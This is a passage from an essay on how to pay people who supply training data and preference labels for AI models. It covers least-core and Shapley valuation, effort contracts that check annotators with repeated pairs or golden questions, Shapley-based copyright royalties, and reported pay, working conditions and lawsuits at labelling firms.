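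No contributor receives more than their leave-one-out value in the core. If one did, the others would together receive less than they could produce without that person. The 50 generalists would therefore get nothing, because the developer needs only one of them and could always find another who would accept less. That division is stable, but only because the workers have no bargaining power. The core is more useful for setting prices with universities or labelling firms that could sell their data to a rival developer, provided v(S) reflects what those rivals would pay.

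Computing the least core exactly requires the score of every coalition, but Yan and Procaccia prove that a modest random sample of coalitions is enough to find payments that pass the test for most of them. They compared the least core with Shapley estimates, using 5,000 to 50,000 coalition scores for each. A standard Shapley estimator would have needed 2.17 million scores to converge on an artificial task with 200 training points. When they removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked points and retrained, the least core identified important points better than the Shapley estimates on artificial data and slightly better on photographs of dogs and fish.

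Later results are mixed. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments and found the method so sensitive to the details of the learning problem that it was difficult to apply. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) reports that the least core did better on some datasets and the Shapley value on another. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), a new way of computing the least core beat both the Shapley value and the older version in nearly all comparisons. All of these experiments treated single training points as the players and tested the rankings by removing points. That shows whether a ranking is useful for training, but not whether the payments would persuade anyone to stay.

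### Contracts that pay for care

*How Humans Help LLMs* starts from effort instead of contribution and treats pay as a *principal-agent* problem, the standard economic model of an employer who can't observe how hard someone works. The company offers a contract, and the annotator then chooses η, the share of pairs to label with care, by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company checks n labels and bases the payment on the results. Companies usually check labels against an expert's, but the paper proposes showing the annotator some pairs twice instead.

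If the annotator cares only about average pay, a simple formula gives exactly the right incentive. Suppose careful work on a share η of the pairs takes effort worth 100η² dollars, the annotator could earn $300 elsewhere, and the company wants η = 0.9. A careful annotator sometimes changes their mind, so the chance of a consistent answer is (1 + 0.9η)/2. The company can offer $19 plus $400 times the share of repeated pairs that the annotator answers consistently. The annotator's expected pay minus effort is then

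219 + 180η − 100η²,

which is highest at η = 0.9. The expected payment is $381, which covers the $300 and $81 for effort.

With only one repeated pair, this contract would pay either $19 or $419. Most people would want extra money to accept that much risk. As the number of checks, n, grows, the payment becomes more predictable and the company's extra cost falls. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares how quickly it falls under two kinds of contract.

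A *linear* contract, like the one above, pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. Under such a contract, the company's loss, compared with observing effort perfectly, falls in proportion to 1/n. The researchers prove that no contract, linear or not, can make this loss fall faster.

A *binary* contract pays a base salary plus a bonus if the annotator passes enough checks. With n checks, the loss then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 400 divides the loss by about 2.3, compared with 4 under a linear contract. The binary contract does worse because the bonus rewards extra care only near the pass mark. Annotators well above the mark lose little by reducing their effort, so they do so until failing becomes a real risk, and the company has to compensate them for that risk.

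The quality of each check matters as well. If a check has a pass rate of (1 + cη)/2, the loss under a linear contract is proportional to

(1 − c²η²) / (c²n).

The company could compare labels with an expert's instead of using repeated pairs with c = 0.9 and η = 0.9. To do as well, it would need about 1.7 times as many checks on pairs where 95 per cent of people agree (c = 0.81), and roughly 1,500 times as many on pairs where only 60 per cent agree (c = 0.04).

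Companies can also check effort by mixing *golden questions*, which have known answers, into the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a base salary plus a bonus for annotators whose answers indicate enough effort. They estimate effort by maximum likelihood, choosing the effort level that makes the observed answers most probable. If effort were fixed, the chance of wrongly denying someone the bonus would shrink exponentially with the number of questions, n. Because annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark, the uncertainty shrinks only at a rate of 1/√(n log n). This holds for a wide range of tests, not just for counting consistent answers.

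Golden questions need clear answers, because if people are evenly divided on a pair, nobody can tell whether an annotator was careful or guessing. They also need to look like ordinary questions, or annotators will concentrate only on them. Liu and colleagues choose the pairs that a reward model is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human label on over 90 per cent of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about.

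They then tested two kinds of check question with 90 annotators recruited through Prolific, a site for online studies. The golden questions came from the reward model, and the others were explicit instructions like those used in surveys, such as a request to select the first option. For each kind, the researchers compared annotators who got every check right with those who made a mistake. The gap in accuracy on the remaining questions was larger for the golden questions, so they were better for identifying careful annotators. The experiment didn't compare levels of pay, so it doesn't show how much a bonus improves anyone's work.

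Both kinds of contract avoid the worst features of Shapley pay. Neither reduces an annotator's pay for being redundant, and contracts that use repeated pairs don't reduce it for consistent dissent either. Golden questions are less safe for dissenters, because the reward model's certainty reflects the majority. Both kinds of contract reward only the behaviour that their checks can detect.

Neither contract divides the gain from the model. In the example, the annotator ends up with $300 after subtracting effort, exactly what they could have earned elsewhere, and the company keeps the rest however valuable the labels are. The contract is designed to be best for the company, so it would still be optimal under the theory if an annotator had poor alternatives and got a low wage as a result.

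### Royalties on what a model produces

The nearest worked-out proposal for Shapley payments concerns copyright. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, would let developers train on copyrighted work in exchange for a share of the revenue. The players are copyright owners, and each paid-for output is a separate game. For an output x, the utility of a group S is

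v(S) = log( p_S(x) / p_∅(x) ),

where p_S(x) is the probability that a model trained on the group's data would produce x, and p_∅(x) is the probability for a model trained only on public-domain data. An owner's royalty share is their Shapley value divided by the sum of everyone's, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose the first owner's data make an image 8 times as likely and the second owner's make it twice as likely. If both together make it 16 times as likely, the owners' Shapley values in bits (logarithms to base 2) are 3 and 1, and they split the royalty 75 to 25. If both together make it only 8 times as likely, because the second owner's data add nothing to the first's, the Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5, and the split is about 83 to 17.

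The developer first keeps a fraction of the revenue. Wang and colleagues suggest setting this fraction by treating the developer as an indispensable player, so the contributors' share would again depend on how much the sources overlap. To save computation, the developer could calculate shares for only a random sample of outputs and apply the averages to the day's total income. This is accurate if the price of an output is unrelated to how its royalty is split.

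In experiments, the method gave the largest shares to the owners one would expect. With an image model trained on paintings by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, it gave each painter the largest share for images in his style. With a small language model and a text written like a medical abstract, it gave the largest share to a collection of medical abstracts and the next largest to a collection of full medical papers. Proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value, probably because much of that text isn't in English.

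When the request was for a Coca-Cola logo, the scheme divided the royalty almost equally among the four brands in the training data, none of which was Coca-Cola. Wang and colleagues regard this as sensible because it favours nobody. But the shares add up to 100 per cent however much the owners contributed, so four owners who each add 0.01 bits receive the same money as four who each add 2 bits. A fairer scheme would make the total royalty depend on the total contribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that efficiency loses its meaning once the values become ratios, and suggest that another semivalue might be more suitable.

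They expect the scheme to work best with a few data owners who each have a large effect on the model. Small sources would get tiny, noisy payments, and owners could still gain by splitting or copying their data. Paying thousands of annotators this way would raise all of these problems.

Royalties also suit preference labels less well than they suit paintings, because labels often teach a model what to avoid. Someone whose labels taught a model to refuse dangerous requests would earn royalties mainly on refusals, which few customers pay for. Royalties could still suit a firm that supplies a large preference dataset for a paid product, such as a medical assistant, whose customers pay for better answers.

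### What feedback workers earn now

Contributors are mostly paid by the hour, and rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, listed 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In the typical category of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. These gaps suggest that bargaining and recruitment affect pay at least as much as the value of the labels does, though they may partly reflect differences between jobs in the same category.

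Less specialised workers earn far less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About a quarter of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid when no tasks were available. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce a $15 hourly wage to less than $12. The unions had an interest in the findings, and 160 people may not be typical, but AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites an estimate that about 34 per cent of working time on a platform is unpaid.

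Mercor, one of the largest training-data platforms, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a Mercor worker who uses the name Katya. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, which other workers reviewed. The project paused two days after she started, and a manager later announced that it was cancelled.

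Assessment affects pay mainly when work is rejected or workers lose access to a platform. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes a complaint alleging that Scale AI promised workers $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce their payments. AlgorithmWatch interviewed a worker in India who had earned $20 to $30 on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, before the company suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. In the US survey, more than half of the workers given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Such a time limit penalises careful work, which an effort contract would reward.

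None of these accounts describes a company that pays people by their measured effect on a model, though a developer could use such a measure privately. The high rates for lawyers resemble the specialist's premium in the example with 50 generalists, but they come from competition for scarce skills, and the lawyer knows the rate before starting. Under Shapley pay, the lawyer would learn the rate only after the developer had trained and tested the model.

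The law may also limit how much risk a developer can pass on. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports that annotators sued Surge AI for treating them as independent contractors and so denying them California's minimum wage and overtime. The law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale AI settled similar claims for that amount while denying liability. If annotators count as employees, a developer must pay C at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, whatever C's Shapley value, and can use the values only to set bonuses above that minimum.
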